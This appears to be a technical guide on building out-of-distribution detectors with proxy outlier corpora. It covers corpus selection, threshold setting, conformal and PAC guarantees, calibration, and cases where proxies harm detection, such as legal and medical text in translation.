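*Beyond Clean Training Data* addresses the reverse problem, outliers hidden in the in-distribution training set, and uses scores more gradually. Every example starts with a weight of 1. As training proceeds, the method estimates the share of outliers and lowers the weights of examples that score as outliers toward 0, or toward −1 if the detector can learn from negative examples. Examples near the boundary get intermediate weights, which limits the damage from mistakes. The paper tests the method on images, but the problem also occurs in text. For example, a crawl of news articles may contain cookie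 notices and copyright lines, and a detector trained on these will learn to accept them.

### A checklist for choosing a corpus

1. Write down which text the model should accept, so that it is clear which proxies would be contamination.
2. Choose real text from many sources and topics, including some close to the in-distribution text.
3. Start with about 10,000 texts, and add new kinds of text before adding more of the same.
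4. Use the same unit as the model's input (sentences, requests or documents), match the lengths, and process both corpora with the same code.
5. Run the surface classifier and the format swap.
6. Remove known in-distribution sources and near-duplicates, then read a sample of the most familiar proxies that remain.
7. Fit the detector with a second corpus as well, and compare the results for each outlier source and the false alarms for each class.

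## Tuning the detector and setting its threshold

Papers use "calibration" in three senses. It can mean choosing a detector's hyperparameters, the settings that aren't learned during training, such as the weight λ of the added loss in outlier exposure. It can also mean setting the detector's threshold, or adjusting a model's confidence to match its accuracy, so that answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time.

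Proxy outliers are often good enough for comparing hyperparameters, but a threshold based on them can miss most real outliers. Whether they help with confidence estimates depends partly on whether any answer to an outlier can be correct.

### Choosing hyperparameters

A builder can choose λ by training a detector with each of several values and comparing how well they detect a set of outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues used separate validation outliers for this and settled on λ = 0.5 for images and 1 for text. Their appendix describes the validation outliers only for images. Apart from random noise, these were all altered in-distribution images, such as averages of two photographs, or photographs cut into 16 squares and rearranged. Rough equivalents for text would be sentences with shuffled words, or the first half of one document joined to the second half of another.

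Artificial outliers of this kind can be useful for tuning even if they fail in training, as the noisy images did, because the classifier memorizes them. Choosing among a few values of λ leaves little room for memorizing the outliers, though the risk grows with the number of settings compared.

AP-OOD, which pools token embeddings with attention, has more settings to choose. Hofmann and colleagues tried 20 combinations of β, which controls how unequal the token weights are, and the number of vectors per direction. They kept the combination with the highest AUROC on held-out text from C4, or from ParaCrawl for translation. They call this version unsupervised because it doesn't train on outliers, but its settings still depend on proxy outliers. The Mahalanobis distance has no comparable settings, so it didn't benefit from this tuning.

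The table shows the average share of outliers that AP-OOD missed on the summarization task for different values of β, with the threshold set to accept 95% of BBC articles.

| β | Missed, using inputs | Missed, using outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1/32 | 25.4% | 53.9% |
| 0.25 | 4.0% | 33.7% |
| 0.5 | 5.9% | 16.6% |
| 1 | 10.9% | 18.6% |
| 2 | 18.2% | 18.3% |

The best value for inputs, 0.25, worked poorly for outputs, so builders can't safely copy a setting from another detector. C4 was a good guide for choosing a version of the detector. The version Hofmann and colleagues chose with it missed 4.67% of outliers on inputs, compared with 3.61% for the best version in their follow-up comparisons, which used the test outliers themselves. This may be partly because C4 contains a lot of news and two of the four test sources were news.

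Proxies are a worse guide when they are too easy to detect. Suppose that in-distribution scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0, that both kinds of outliers follow bell curves with higher means, and that all the standard deviations are 1. A builder compares two settings:

| Setting | Mean score, proxies | Mean score, real outliers | AUROC, proxies | AUROC, real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
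| A | 4 | 2 | 99.8% | 92.1% |
| B | 5 | 1.5 | 99.98% | 85.6% |

B does slightly better on the proxies but clearly worse on the real outliers. When every setting scores above 99%, the remaining differences are weak evidence of how the settings will perform on harder cases.

How a builder divides the proxies also matters. In *SCOPE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used proxies to choose which layer of a frozen language model a detector should read. For each layer, they fitted a logistic regression to in-distribution text and 70% of a development set of outliers, and they chose the layer with the highest AUROC on the other 30%. Both parts come from the same source, so a layer could score highest because it makes that source easy to recognize. Holding out a whole source, preferably one close to the in-distribution text, would be a stricter check.

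### Two rules for the threshold, and a day of traffic

A builder can set the threshold so that a chosen share of in-distribution text, usually 95%, passes, or so that the detector catches a chosen share of the proxies. To compare these rules, take setting A and suppose the system receives 10,000 requests a day, 100 of them real outliers. The last row of the table shows a rule that requires a sample of real outliers.

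| Rule | Threshold | Proxies caught | Real outliers caught | False alarms per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch 95% of proxies | 2.355 | 95% | 36 of 100 | 92 | 28% |
| Pass 95% of in-distribution text | 1.645 | 99% | 64 of 100 | 495 | 11% |
| Catch 95% of real outliers | 0.355 | over 99.9% | 95 of 100 | 3,577 | 3% |

A builder who follows the proxy rule expects to catch 95 outliers a day but catches only 36. The error arises entirely because the proxies score higher than the real outliers, and the builder could not see it in the tuning data. If the proxies were instead harder to detect than the real outliers, with a mean score of 1, the same rule would set the threshold at −0.645 and raise more than 7,300 false alarms a day.

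The in-distribution rule produces the expected 495 false alarms whatever the outliers look like, but it does not predict how many outliers will get through. A builder who estimated that number from the proxies would expect to miss one outlier a day, but the true number is 36.

The in-distribution rule isn't the better choice in every case. Lowering the threshold from 2.355 to 1.645 catches 28 more outliers but raises 403 more false alarms, or between 14 and 15 for each additional outlier. That may be acceptable for a medical assistant that would otherwise give dangerous advice, but it may not be for a news summarizer whose worst failure is a useless summary. The 95% in the usual rule is a convention, and a builder should choose the figure based on the consequences of missed outliers and false alarms.

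The threshold can also be set without proxies or labels, based on how many false alarms people can handle. If staff can check 100 requests a day, the system can send them the 100 with the highest scores. In the example, this puts the threshold at about 2.46, and the staff would find 32 outliers and 68 false alarms.

Precision also depends on how common outliers are. At a threshold of 1.645, precision would rise from 11% to 59% if 1,000 of the 10,000 requests were outliers. The builder chooses the share of proxies in a tuning set, so it doesn't indicate the share of outliers in real traffic. A threshold that gives the best accuracy on an equal mix of BBC articles and C4 documents therefore suits a system in which half the inputs are outliers, which is rare.

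### Guaranteeing a false alarm rate

The example assumed that the builder knew the exact distribution of in-distribution scores. In practice, the builder has to estimate the threshold from a sample. Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that gives a guarantee even for a small sample, without assuming a bell curve. Gupta, Kaur and colleagues (2025), in *Polysemantic Dropout*, use it to detect unfamiliar questions to medical language models. The method compares the score of a new text x with those of n held-out in-distribution texts:

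p(x) = (1 + number of held-out texts that score at least as high as x) / (n + 1)

The detector flags x if p(x) is no higher than a chosen limit ε. With 99 held-out texts and ε = 5%, it flags x if at most four of them score at least as high as x. If x is also in-distribution, it is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks (ignoring ties), so the chance of a false alarm is 5%. The detector can never flag anything unless the held-out sample contains at least 1/ε − 1 texts, which is 99 for a limit of 1%.

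This guarantee is an average over the samples that the builder might have drawn. For a threshold set from a single sample of 99 texts, the true false alarm rate has a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points around 5%. In the day of traffic, that means an average of 495 false alarms, with a standard deviation of about 215. With 1,999 texts, the standard deviation shrinks to half a percentage point, or about 48 false alarms. In-distribution text is usually plentiful, so the builder has little reason to use a small sample.

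The builder must not train the detector on the held-out texts, because detectors tend to score training texts as too familiar. Hofmann and colleagues saw this with AP-OOD. When they used few directions with many vectors each and trained on a small dataset of, for example, 10,000 texts, the training texts had much smaller distances than held-out ones. A threshold set on the training texts would have been too low and raised too many false alarms.

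The guarantee also requires that future in-distribution texts resemble the held-out ones. Gupta and colleagues tested the guarantee on two models. For EYE-LLaMA, which answers questions about eye care, the false alarm rate stayed below every limit they tried, up to 50%. For MentaLLaMA, which analyzes posts about mental health, the rate exceeded some of the higher limits, which they attribute to the calibration data. Changes in the mix of users can cause a similar problem. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) reports a test on detecting false statements by language models. The standard method came close to its target on average, but its results varied more under such changes than those of a method designed for them.

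*Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026), which covers eight small language models and four datasets, found that changing the quantization (the precision of the model's stored weights) or the temperature (the randomness of its output) could shift the scores enough to invalidate the threshold. A builder who compresses a model to save memory should therefore set the threshold again.

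Setting the threshold does not make the detector better at telling outliers from familiar text. *ConformalGuard* (2026), which applies conformal thresholds to language-model classifiers that detect phishing, points out that these thresholds leave the order of the scores unchanged. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) notes that controlling false alarms often reduces the power to detect outliers.

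Builders can still use proxies to improve the detector's ranking and then set the threshold without them. Li, Wang and colleagues used development outliers to fit the detector and choose a layer, then set the threshold with separate in-distribution text. Their guarantee covers only false alarms, and they tested experimentally how well the detector catches outliers.

### Guaranteeing a detection rate

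Guaranteeing that a detector catches, say, 95% of real outliers requires information about real outliers. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, showed that this information can come from unlabeled traffic. Their method needs a clean in-distribution sample, a mixed sample in which the outliers are not labeled, and the share α of outliers in the mixed sample.

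In the day of traffic, a threshold of 1.645 flags 559 of the 10,000 requests. The clean sample shows that 5% of in-distribution requests score above this threshold, so about 495 of the flagged requests should be false alarms. The other 64 must be outliers, and since there are 100 outliers in total, the detection rate is 64%. In general,

detection rate = [ flagged share of mixed sample − (1 − α) · flagged share of clean sample ] / α

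The builder computes this for many thresholds and picks the highest one that reaches the target rate, which keeps false alarms as low as possible. In theory, a weak detector can reach the target too, but it will raise more false alarms.

The difficulty is that the outliers make up a small difference between two large numbers. By chance alone, the number of flagged requests varies by about 23 from day to day, so the estimate of 64 could easily have been 41 or 87. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues prove that the method works with probability 1 − δ if both samples contain more than

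n = ½ · ln[ 2 / (1 − √(1 − δ)) ] · (1/ε)² · ((2 − α)/α)²

texts, where ε is now the amount by which the detection rate may fall short of the target. To be 95% sure of catching at least 90% of outliers while aiming for 95%, a builder would need about 7,900 texts in each sample if half the traffic consists of outliers, 315,000 if a tenth does, and 35 million if 1% does.

These numbers are pessimistic. In a simulation with 1% outliers and only 10,000 examples in each sample, the method detected 93% of outliers on average, against a target of 98%. With 10% outliers, it detected 97.5%. The other tests used images and tables of measurements, not text.

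The builder must also know α, or at least an upper limit on it. An upper limit preserves the guarantee as long as outliers tend to score higher than in-distribution inputs, but it can cause many more false alarms. Suppose the builder in the example wants to catch 95% of outliers and believes they make up 2% of requests instead of 1%. The calculation then treats an extra 1% of the traffic as outliers that look exactly like in-distribution text. To catch 95% of the supposed 2%, the detector has to flag 90% of in-distribution requests, compared with 36% if the builder had used the correct share. In the experiments, overestimating α by one percentage point or less raised the false alarm rate by 1 to 34 percentage points.

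A builder who replaced the mixed sample with BBC articles and C4 documents would know α exactly and could make the sample as large as they liked. But the guarantee would then cover only outliers drawn from C4, because the proof assumes that future outliers come from the same distribution as those in the mixed sample. For the same reason, it does not hold against an attacker who changes tactics. Proxies can at most help a builder test the code before real traffic arrives.

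### Confidence when some questions are unfamiliar

For many systems, the important question is whether an answer is right, and a model can answer an outlier correctly. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) studied when a model should decline to answer. They trained BERT on SQuAD, where each question comes with a Wikipedia passage that contains the answer. Each test mixed SQuAD questions with an equal number from one of five other datasets. The model correctly answered 81% of the SQuAD questions, between 40% and 48% of the questions from four of the other datasets, and 18% from the fifth.

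The model's softmax probability was a poor guide to which answers to trust. When it was 0.6, the answer was right about 80% of the time for SQuAD questions but only 45% for other questions. Rescaling the probability cannot correct this, because 0.6 would have to become 0.8 for SQuAD questions and 0.45 for the others.

Kamath and colleagues trained a calibrator, a separate classifier that predicts whether the model's answer is right. The calibrator was a random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees. Its seven features were the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the model's five highest probabilities. The training data combined 1,600 SQuAD questions with 1,600 from one outside dataset. The test used a different outside dataset, and they averaged the results over all 20 pairs of outside datasets.

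The table shows coverage, the share of questions that the system can answer while keeping its accuracy on those answers at 80% or 90%.

| Basis for declining to answer | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Softmax probability, with outside data added to the model's training | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator, SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
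| Calibrator, SQuAD and outside data | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Outlier detector | 37.9% | 14.3% |
| Perfect knowledge of which answers are right | 74.9% | 66.6% |

Data from one outside dataset helped with another, but most of the improvement came without it. At 80% accuracy, the calibrator gained 5.4 points of coverage over the softmax probability with SQuAD alone, and outside data added another 2.4. Averaging the model's probabilities over 30 runs, each with a different random set of neurons switched off, reached 57.5% coverage without outside data, but took 30 times as much computation.

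The gains were larger when the two outside datasets were similar. TriviaQA and SearchQA, which both use web snippets as passages, each improved results on the other. No other dataset improved results much on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

The outlier detector used the same features and training data as the calibrator, but learned to predict whether a question came from SQuAD. Its coverage was 10 points below that of the plain softmax probability, because it couldn't identify which questions from outside SQuAD the model would answer correctly. Ren and colleagues similarly found that, for the BBC summarizer, the best detector of unfamiliar articles was not the best predictor of bad summaries.

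Kamath and colleagues used outside questions with known answers because they needed to mark the model right or wrong. A page from C4 has no question and no answer, so it can serve as a proxy outlier but not as training data for this calibrator. A builder would have to find public datasets for the same task or pay people to label some of the model's outputs.

### Outlier exposure and confidence

If an outlier belongs to none of a classifier's classes, every prediction on it is wrong, so the builder doesn't need to label it. The classifier's confidence should be as low as possible, which is what outlier exposure trains for. Hendrycks and colleagues tested whether this training improves calibration, but only on images. Outliers made up half of each test set, and they counted every prediction on an outlier as an error.

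They first adjusted all the classifiers with temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a number T before the softmax. A T above 1 lowers confidence. They chose T on held-out in-distribution images, so the adjustment did not account for outliers. To measure the remaining calibration error, they grouped predictions with similar confidence and took the root mean square of the differences between each group's average confidence and its accuracy.

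| In-distribution images | Error with temperature scaling | Error after outlier exposure as well |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 22.3% | 4.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.4% | 9.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 14.7% | 8.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 12.0% | 6.9% |

Some error remains partly because a classifier with K classes can't have a confidence below 1/K. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore also tried stretching the scale so that 1/K becomes zero:

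new confidence = (confidence − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

This lowered the error on CIFAR-10 from 9.3% to 6.7%. With ten classes, the formula hardly changes confident predictions, lowering 90% to 89%. A sentiment classifier has only two classes, so the formula would lower a well-calibrated confidence of 75% on a film review to 50%. It would correct the classifier's confidence on outliers but make it less accurate on ordinary reviews.

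The equal mix of in-distribution images and outliers also makes the benefit look larger than it would be in most systems. If only 1% of inputs are outliers, the average error depends almost entirely on in-distribution inputs, for which temperature scaling was designed. Kamath and colleagues' calibrator likewise had almost no advantage over the softmax probability when all the questions came from SQuAD.

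## When proxy and real outliers differ, and how to test for it

A detector trained with proxy outliers can be worse at recognizing some real outliers than one built without them. In one translation experiment, a detector that used web sentences as proxies tended to score legal sentences as more familiar than sentences from the model's training source.

### The detector estimates a ratio

Let p(x) be the probability density of in-distribution text and q(x) that of the proxies. A detector trained on equal numbers of both outputs s(x), the probability that x is a proxy. At any given x, its average loss is proportional to

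−p(x) log(1 − s) − q(x) log s

Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives p/(1 − s) = q/s, so the best output is

s = q / (p + q)

The detector's score rises with q/p, so it ranks texts by that ratio. A text gets a high score if it is more typical of the proxies than of the in-distribution source, so being rare in the in-distribution source is not enough.

Suppose all text falls into three regions of equal size. For a news model, region 1 might be ordinary news, region 2 formal legal prose, and region 3 shopping pages.

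| Region | Share of in-distribution text (p) | Share of proxies (q) | q/p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 0.11 |
| 2 | 9% | 0.5% | 0.056 |
| 3 | 1% | 89.5% | 89.5 |

If all the real outliers are in region 2, a detector that ranks texts by low p has an AUROC of 0.945. Each outlier outranks the 90% of in-distribution texts in region 1 and ties with the 9% in region 2, which gives 0.90 + 0.09/2. A detector that ranks by q/p gives region 2 the lowest score, so each outlier outranks no in-distribution texts and ties with 9% of them, for an AUROC of 0.09/2 = 0.045.

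Testing on more proxies would not reveal the problem. On held-out proxies, ranking by q/p has an AUROC of 94.5%, compared with 94.0% for ranking by low p, so the builder would choose q/p, the detector that fails in use.

The result also depends on a small part of the corpus. If slightly more than 1% of the proxies came from region 2, with correspondingly fewer from region 3, the ratio in region 2 would exceed the ratio in region 1 and the AUROC would jump to 94.5%. In a corpus of 10,000 texts, that means about 110 legal texts instead of 50. A real detector would change less abruptly because it has to estimate the densities from a sample.

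Outlier exposure has the same weakness. Suppose there are two classes, the added loss has weight 1 and the text's label looks clear. The ideal classifier would then be 95% confident on text in region 1, 97% in region 2 and 51% in region 3, so it would be most confident about the real outliers.

### Low density is not a safe alternative

Ranking inputs by r/p, where r(x) is the density of the real outliers, gives the highest AUROC. Ranking by q/p is therefore ideal when the proxies have the same distribution as the real outliers. Ranking by low p is ideal when the real outliers are spread evenly over all possible inputs, since r is then constant. So this ranking also assumes something about the outliers, and real text is not spread evenly over all possible strings of words.

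Estimates of p can also be badly wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues trained PixelCNN++, a model that estimates the probability of an image one pixel at a time, on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. The model gave images of house numbers a higher probability than CIFAR-10 images, so low probability as an OOD score had an AUROC of only 15.8%. Outlier exposure raised this to 75.8%, and it raised the average over eight sets of outliers from 65.8% to 83.7%. A builder who abandons proxies because of the three-region example may therefore get a worse detector.

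### Legal and medical text in translation

Hofmann and colleagues tested detectors with and without proxies on a translation model. They trained the model on English-French sentence pairs from WMT15, the data for a 2015 translation workshop, and fitted the detectors to 100,000 embeddings of WMT15 sentences. The detectors with proxies also used 100,000 embeddings of web sentences from ParaCrawl.

The plain Mahalanobis distance uses only WMT15 and is meant to be high where p is low. The relative distance subtracts the distance to ParaCrawl, so it approximates a ranking by q/p. The table gives the AUROC for both distances and for the attention-pooling detector AP-OOD, all computed from the English input.

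| Outlier source | Plain distance | Relative distance | AP-OOD without proxies | AP-OOD with proxies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information technology | 93.3% | 88.2% | 95.6% | 97.4% |
| Koran | 74.5% | 96.2% | 78.5% | 98.0% |
| Law | 60.5% | 30.1% | 63.2% | 60.3% |
| Medical | 78.6% | 67.2% | 80.2% | 81.3% |
| Subtitles | 87.3% | 91.0% | 87.4% | 95.4% |
| News discussions, development set | 62.0% | 88.6% | 67.6% | 92.3% |
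| News discussions, test set | 62.4% | 87.6% | 69.5% | 91.9% |
| News, 2014 | 49.1% | 84.8% | 56.4% | 89.9% |
| Mean | 71.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% | 88.3% |

Proxies raised both means, mainly because detection improved on the Koran and the three news sources. But the relative distance did worse than the plain distance on medical text, information technology and law, where it fell far below chance.

AP-OOD avoided most of this harm. Its AUROC fell by about three points on law, less than the standard deviation between runs (about four points), and rose slightly on medical text. With unlimited data and model flexibility, minimizing its training loss would also make it rank texts by q/p. In practice, it scores a text by its distance from in-distribution reference values, which may limit how much the proxies distort the ranking.

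However, the proxies made AP-OOD miss more medical sentences at the threshold that accepts 95% of WMT15 sentences, which the AUROC doesn't show. AP-OOD accepted 61.6% of medical sentences without proxies and 79.8% with them. The proxies apparently moved more medical sentences above typical WMT15 scores, but left fewer above the threshold.

The other detectors show the same pattern. Without proxies, the four detectors that read input embeddings accepted between 62% and 69% of medical sentences and between 89% and 92% of legal ones. The four that used proxies accepted between 79% and 82% of medical sentences and between 96% and 97% of legal ones. Flagging sentences at random would accept 95% of each source, so the detectors that used proxies were slightly worse than chance at catching legal text.

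Using the French output instead of the English input did not help the relative distance. Its AUROC was 30.4% on law and 66.2% on medical text, compared with 64.2% and 78.2% for the plain distance.

### Ren and colleagues' figures, and word overlap

Ren and colleagues had run the same comparison with the same two corpora. The table adds two of their other measurements. Word overlap is the share of a source's distinct word sequences that also occur in a sample of WMT15, calculated as the geometric mean of the shares for sequences of one, two, three and four words. BLEURT is an automatic measure of translation quality, and higher scores are better.

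| Source | Word overlap | Plain distance, AUROC | Relative distance, AUROC | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out WMT15 | 8.3% | – | – | 0.674 |
| Law | 7.7% | 51.1% | 38.9% | 0.781 |
| News discussions, development set | 5.1% | 67.1% | 86.6% | 0.664 |
| News, 2014 | 4.9% | 53.4% | 79.8% | 0.731 |
| News discussions, test set | 4.6% | 67.0% | 86.3% | 0.671 |
| Medical | 4.3% | 70.4% | 84.0% | 0.643 |
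| Information technology | 4.0% | 82.8% | 95.9% | 0.588 |
| Koran | 2.8% | 73.7% | 95.7% | 0.491 |
| Subtitles | 2.8% | 90.0% | 96.9% | 0.552 |
| Reddit comments | 2.5% | 66.8% | 94.3% | 0.565 |

Detection again fell below chance on law, but it improved by almost 14 points on medical text, where Hofmann and colleagues saw a fall of 11. Detection on information technology also changed in opposite directions in the two studies.

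Both teams used WMT15 and ParaCrawl, so the corpora cannot explain this disagreement. A detector estimates the ratio from a model's embeddings, and the two models computed different embeddings. Ren and colleagues trained their model for two million steps, while Hofmann and colleagues trained theirs for 100,000 steps with a different optimizer. Proxies that work for one model may therefore fail for another trained on the same text.

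Ren and colleagues suggest that law is hard to detect because it shares so many words and phrases with the training data. It overlaps with that data nearly as much as held-out WMT15 text does, and its single-word overlap is higher, at 48.8% against 45.4%. This helps explain why even the plain distance performed close to chance, but not why the AUROC fell further when they added proxies, since adding them did not change the overlap between law and WMT15.

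The density ratio may explain the fall. If legal language is rarer in ParaCrawl than in WMT15, q/p is low for legal sentences, and subtracting the background makes them look more familiar. Neither team measured how common legal language is in the two corpora, so this is an inference. But the relative distance's AUROC on law fell by another 12 points when C4 sentences replaced ParaCrawl, with nothing else changed.

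Word overlap does not explain the medical result in Hofmann and colleagues' experiment either. Medical text overlaps with WMT15 about as much as the news discussions do, yet the relative distance got worse on medical text and much better on the discussions.

Legal text had the highest BLEURT scores, so accepting it by mistake did little harm. Ren and colleagues' model translated medical text slightly worse than held-out text, and mistakes in a medical translation can be dangerous. A builder should therefore give more weight to a loss of detection on medical text, even if the average AUROC has improved.

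### Do proxies have to resemble the real outliers?

Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that outlier exposure can help even when the proxies are not close to the test outliers. Their evidence comes from images. The house-number classifier learned from ordinary photographs to detect emojis and other icons, and similar proxies raised the AUPR of a handwritten-digit classifier from 94.2% to 97.0%.

The detailed results also include cases where proxies hardly helped. In this table, FPR95 is the share of in-distribution images wrongly flagged as outliers when the detector catches 95% of the real outliers.

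| Classifier trained on | Test outliers | AUROC before | AUROC after | FPR95 before | FPR95 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | Icons | 96.4% | 99.8% | 11.4% | 0.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 87.9% | 93.3% | 43.5% | 28.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 75.4% | 75.7% | 64.9% | 62.1% |
| 365 kinds of scenes | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 63.0% | 86.5% | 86.3% | 65.3% |
| 365 kinds of scenes | 69 other kinds of scenes | 61.5% | 63.1% | 87.3% | 87.5% |

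As the two rows for the scene classifier show, it had about equal difficulty detecting ImageNet photographs and unseen kinds of scenes before outlier exposure. Outlier exposure improved detection by more than 23 points on ImageNet but by less than two on the unseen scenes. The proxies came from a larger version of ImageNet, the same collection as the ImageNet test images, although Hendrycks and colleagues had removed the 1,000 test classes.

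In the CIFAR experiments, the benefit of proxy outliers depended on which of the two datasets was in-distribution, so similarity between the datasets does not predict the benefit by itself. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10 and its classifier makes many more mistakes, so that classifier may already have been less confident on familiar images. Hendrycks and colleagues did not test this explanation.

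Their text classifiers had no such failures. Even newsgroup posts from a different dataset became easier to distinguish from 20 Newsgroups, with the AUROC rising from 83.1% to 98.7%. But the test did not include unseen topics from 20 Newsgroups, which would be the closest equivalent to the unseen scenes. Posts from another dataset can differ in date, formatting and subject, and any of these differences could help a detector tell them apart.

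### The overlap critique

Wang and colleagues argue that much of outlier exposure's success on standard image benchmarks comes from overlap between the proxies and the test outliers. They mean overlap in how the model represents the two sets, rather than shared images, so that training on the proxies has in effect covered the test outliers.

On a small benchmark with CIFAR-10 as in-distribution data, outlier exposure with 300,000 random web images raised the average AUROC from 93.4% to 98.6%. Wang and colleagues then tested larger networks on ImageNet and on detailed collections of birds, cars and aircraft. Some outliers were new classes, and others were distorted or artistic versions of familiar classes. In these tests, they scored each image by the negative of its largest logit.

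The AUROC averaged 82.7% over ten tests without proxies, 79.1% with photographs of places as proxies, and 74.0% with YFCC-15M, the collection of 15 million photographs. (The paper prints averages of 78.9% and 71.5% for the two proxy sets, which do not match its individual results.) Outlier exposure with the place photographs raised the AUROC on the easier set of new ImageNet classes from 80.3% to 82.4%, but lowered it on the distorted images from 67.9% to 61.8%.

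To test their explanation, Wang and colleagues looked up the images most similar to each test outlier among the in-distribution images and the proxies. On the small benchmark, the nearest neighbors were proxies. On the large one, this was not consistently so. They also measured the average distance from each outlier to its K nearest proxies:

distance(O, A) = (1 / (K·|O|)) · Σᵢ Σₖ d(zᵢ, aᵢₖ)

where O is the set of test outliers and A the set of proxies. The vector zᵢ is the embedding of outlier i, scaled to length 1, and aᵢₖ is that of its k-th nearest proxy. Detection got worse as this distance increased, on both benchmarks. A second measure, which compared the two distributions as a whole, gave the same result.

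The search for neighbors used models already trained with outlier exposure. This training gives proxies and detected outliers similar outputs, so some of the similarity may be a result of successful training rather than its cause. The large benchmark differs from the small one in its networks, number of classes and inclusion of distorted images, so the loss of performance may have several causes.

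Their findings are still compatible with the house-number result. House numbers occupy a small part of the space of images, and p is close to zero almost everywhere else, so even a few proxies in the general area of an emoji make q/p high there. Training images of 1,000 kinds of objects cover far more of the space. Many outliers then lie in gaps between classes, where p is not so low and the exact number of proxies matters.

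A customer-service model for one bank handles a narrow range of requests, so training it on Wikipedia sentences as proxy outliers may help it flag a recipe, but perhaps not an unfamiliar banking request. A news summarizer or a translation model accepts a much wider range of text, and its outlier detection depends more on whether the proxies cover the kinds of outliers it will encounter. C4 contains a lot of news, which may partly explain the excellent results on CNN articles in the summarization tests.

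Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge that a boundary learned from proxies may not work for the outliers a detector encounters in use, and that it is unclear how well results on specific datasets indicate a general ability to detect outliers.

### What learning theory rules out

More in-distribution data cannot solve this problem in general. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved that no learning method that sees only in-distribution data can be guaranteed to approach the best possible error when the outliers may come from any distribution, including ones that overlap with in-distribution text.

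To see why, suppose that half the inputs in deployment are outliers, and that these outliers are either all in region 2 or all in region 3.

| Regions the detector flags | Error if outliers are in region 2 | Error if outliers are in region 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 only | 4.5% | 54.5% |
| 3 only | 50.5% | 0.5% |
| 2 and 3 | 5% | 5% |

The best rule flags only region 2 in one case and only region 3 in the other. The in-distribution training data is identical in both cases, so no amount of it can help a learning method choose between the two rules. Flagging both regions is a reasonable compromise but is not the best rule in either case.

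Proxies provide a basis for choosing. With the proxies in the earlier example, a detector would flag only region 3. This is right if the real outliers resemble the proxies, but if they are in region 2, the detector would miss them all. The theorem concerns learning without outliers, but the same reasoning applies to proxies if the real outliers can differ from them.

This example depends on overlap. If region 1 contained all the in-distribution text, flagging everything else would be the best rule in both cases. Fang, Li and colleagues found that learning can fail even without overlap if the range of possible inputs is infinite and the family of detectors has limited flexibility. This is because the family may not contain a boundary that suits every possible set of outliers.

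They also proved that learning is possible under more restrictive conditions on the data and the detectors. The theory therefore rules out a guarantee for every possible kind of outlier, but does not predict that a particular detector will fail on legal text or CNN articles. A builder has to state which kinds of outlier matter and test the detector on them.

### Separating the sources

For a fair test, each source should have only one role: in-distribution text, proxy outliers for training, outliers for tuning, or outliers for the final test. Removing duplicate documents is not enough. If a builder trains a detector on Wikipedia articles and tests it on Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, the test still measures how well the detector recognizes Wikipedia, even if no text appears in both sets.

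The separation should also cover closely related sources. A web crawl used for training may contain the news sites in the test set, or sites that republish their articles. The builder can remove this text the same way as in-distribution text, first by source and then by shared word sequences.

Research on time series, such as heart recordings and motion-sensor data, offers a useful example of how to test this. Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni (2026), in *Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection*, criticize tests that divide the classes of a single dataset into familiar and unfamiliar ones, because both groups then come from the same sensors and recording conditions, which is often not true in use. They instead take outliers from other datasets, report results for near outliers separately from six groups of far outliers, and show results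 with and without auxiliary outliers. Readers can therefore see that, on one archive, the auxiliary data raised the AUROC for near outliers only from 93.94% to 94.11%.

For text, testing across datasets has the opposite risk, because a detector can rely on differences in formatting. A builder should therefore also include some outliers from the same source as the in-distribution text, such as requests with intents the model has not seen.

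### Leaving out one source at a time

A builder with several public sources can use each of them in turn as the missing outlier. The builder trains the detector on all the others, tests it on the source left out and repeats this for every source. Two comparisons make the result easier to interpret: a detector without proxies, and one whose proxies include different documents from the tested source. Here is an invented example, with the AUROC for each:

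| Tested source | No proxies | Tested source left out | Tested source included |
|---|---|---|---|
| News sites | 68% | 89% | 97% |
| Forum posts | 95% | 98% | 99% |
| Legal documents | 61% | 44% | 93% |

On news sites, proxies from other sources provide most of the possible improvement. Forum posts are easy to detect with or without proxies. On legal documents, proxies from other sources make the detector worse than using no proxies. A test with legal documents among the proxies would have missed this problem, because the detector would have reached an AUROC of 93%.

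How much text to leave out of the proxies depends on what the builder wants to test. Removing one newspaper while keeping fifty others tests whether the detector can recognize a new newspaper. The builder has to remove all the newspapers to find out what happens when the proxies lack a whole kind of text.

The baseline without proxies should use the same embeddings, the same in-distribution data and, where possible, the same type of detector. Otherwise, a better architecture could make the proxies look more useful than they are. The builder should also choose settings without using the held-out source, or that source will influence the detector.

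### Reading the scores

An average over all sources can hide the failures that matter most. The scene classifier's AUROC after outlier exposure averaged 90.6% but was 63.1% on unseen scenes. In the translation tests, AP-OOD averaged 88.3% but scored 60.3% on law. The builder should therefore report results for each source, with separate averages for near and far outliers. Sources should be assigned to these groups before the builder sees the results, for example by measuring their word overlap with the in-distribution text.

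An AUROC below 50% on any source deserves particular attention. Reversing the score would correct that source but worsen results on the others. If the detector without proxies scores above 50% on the same source, the proxies are the likely cause. If both detectors score below 50%, the problem may lie in the embeddings or the choice of score.

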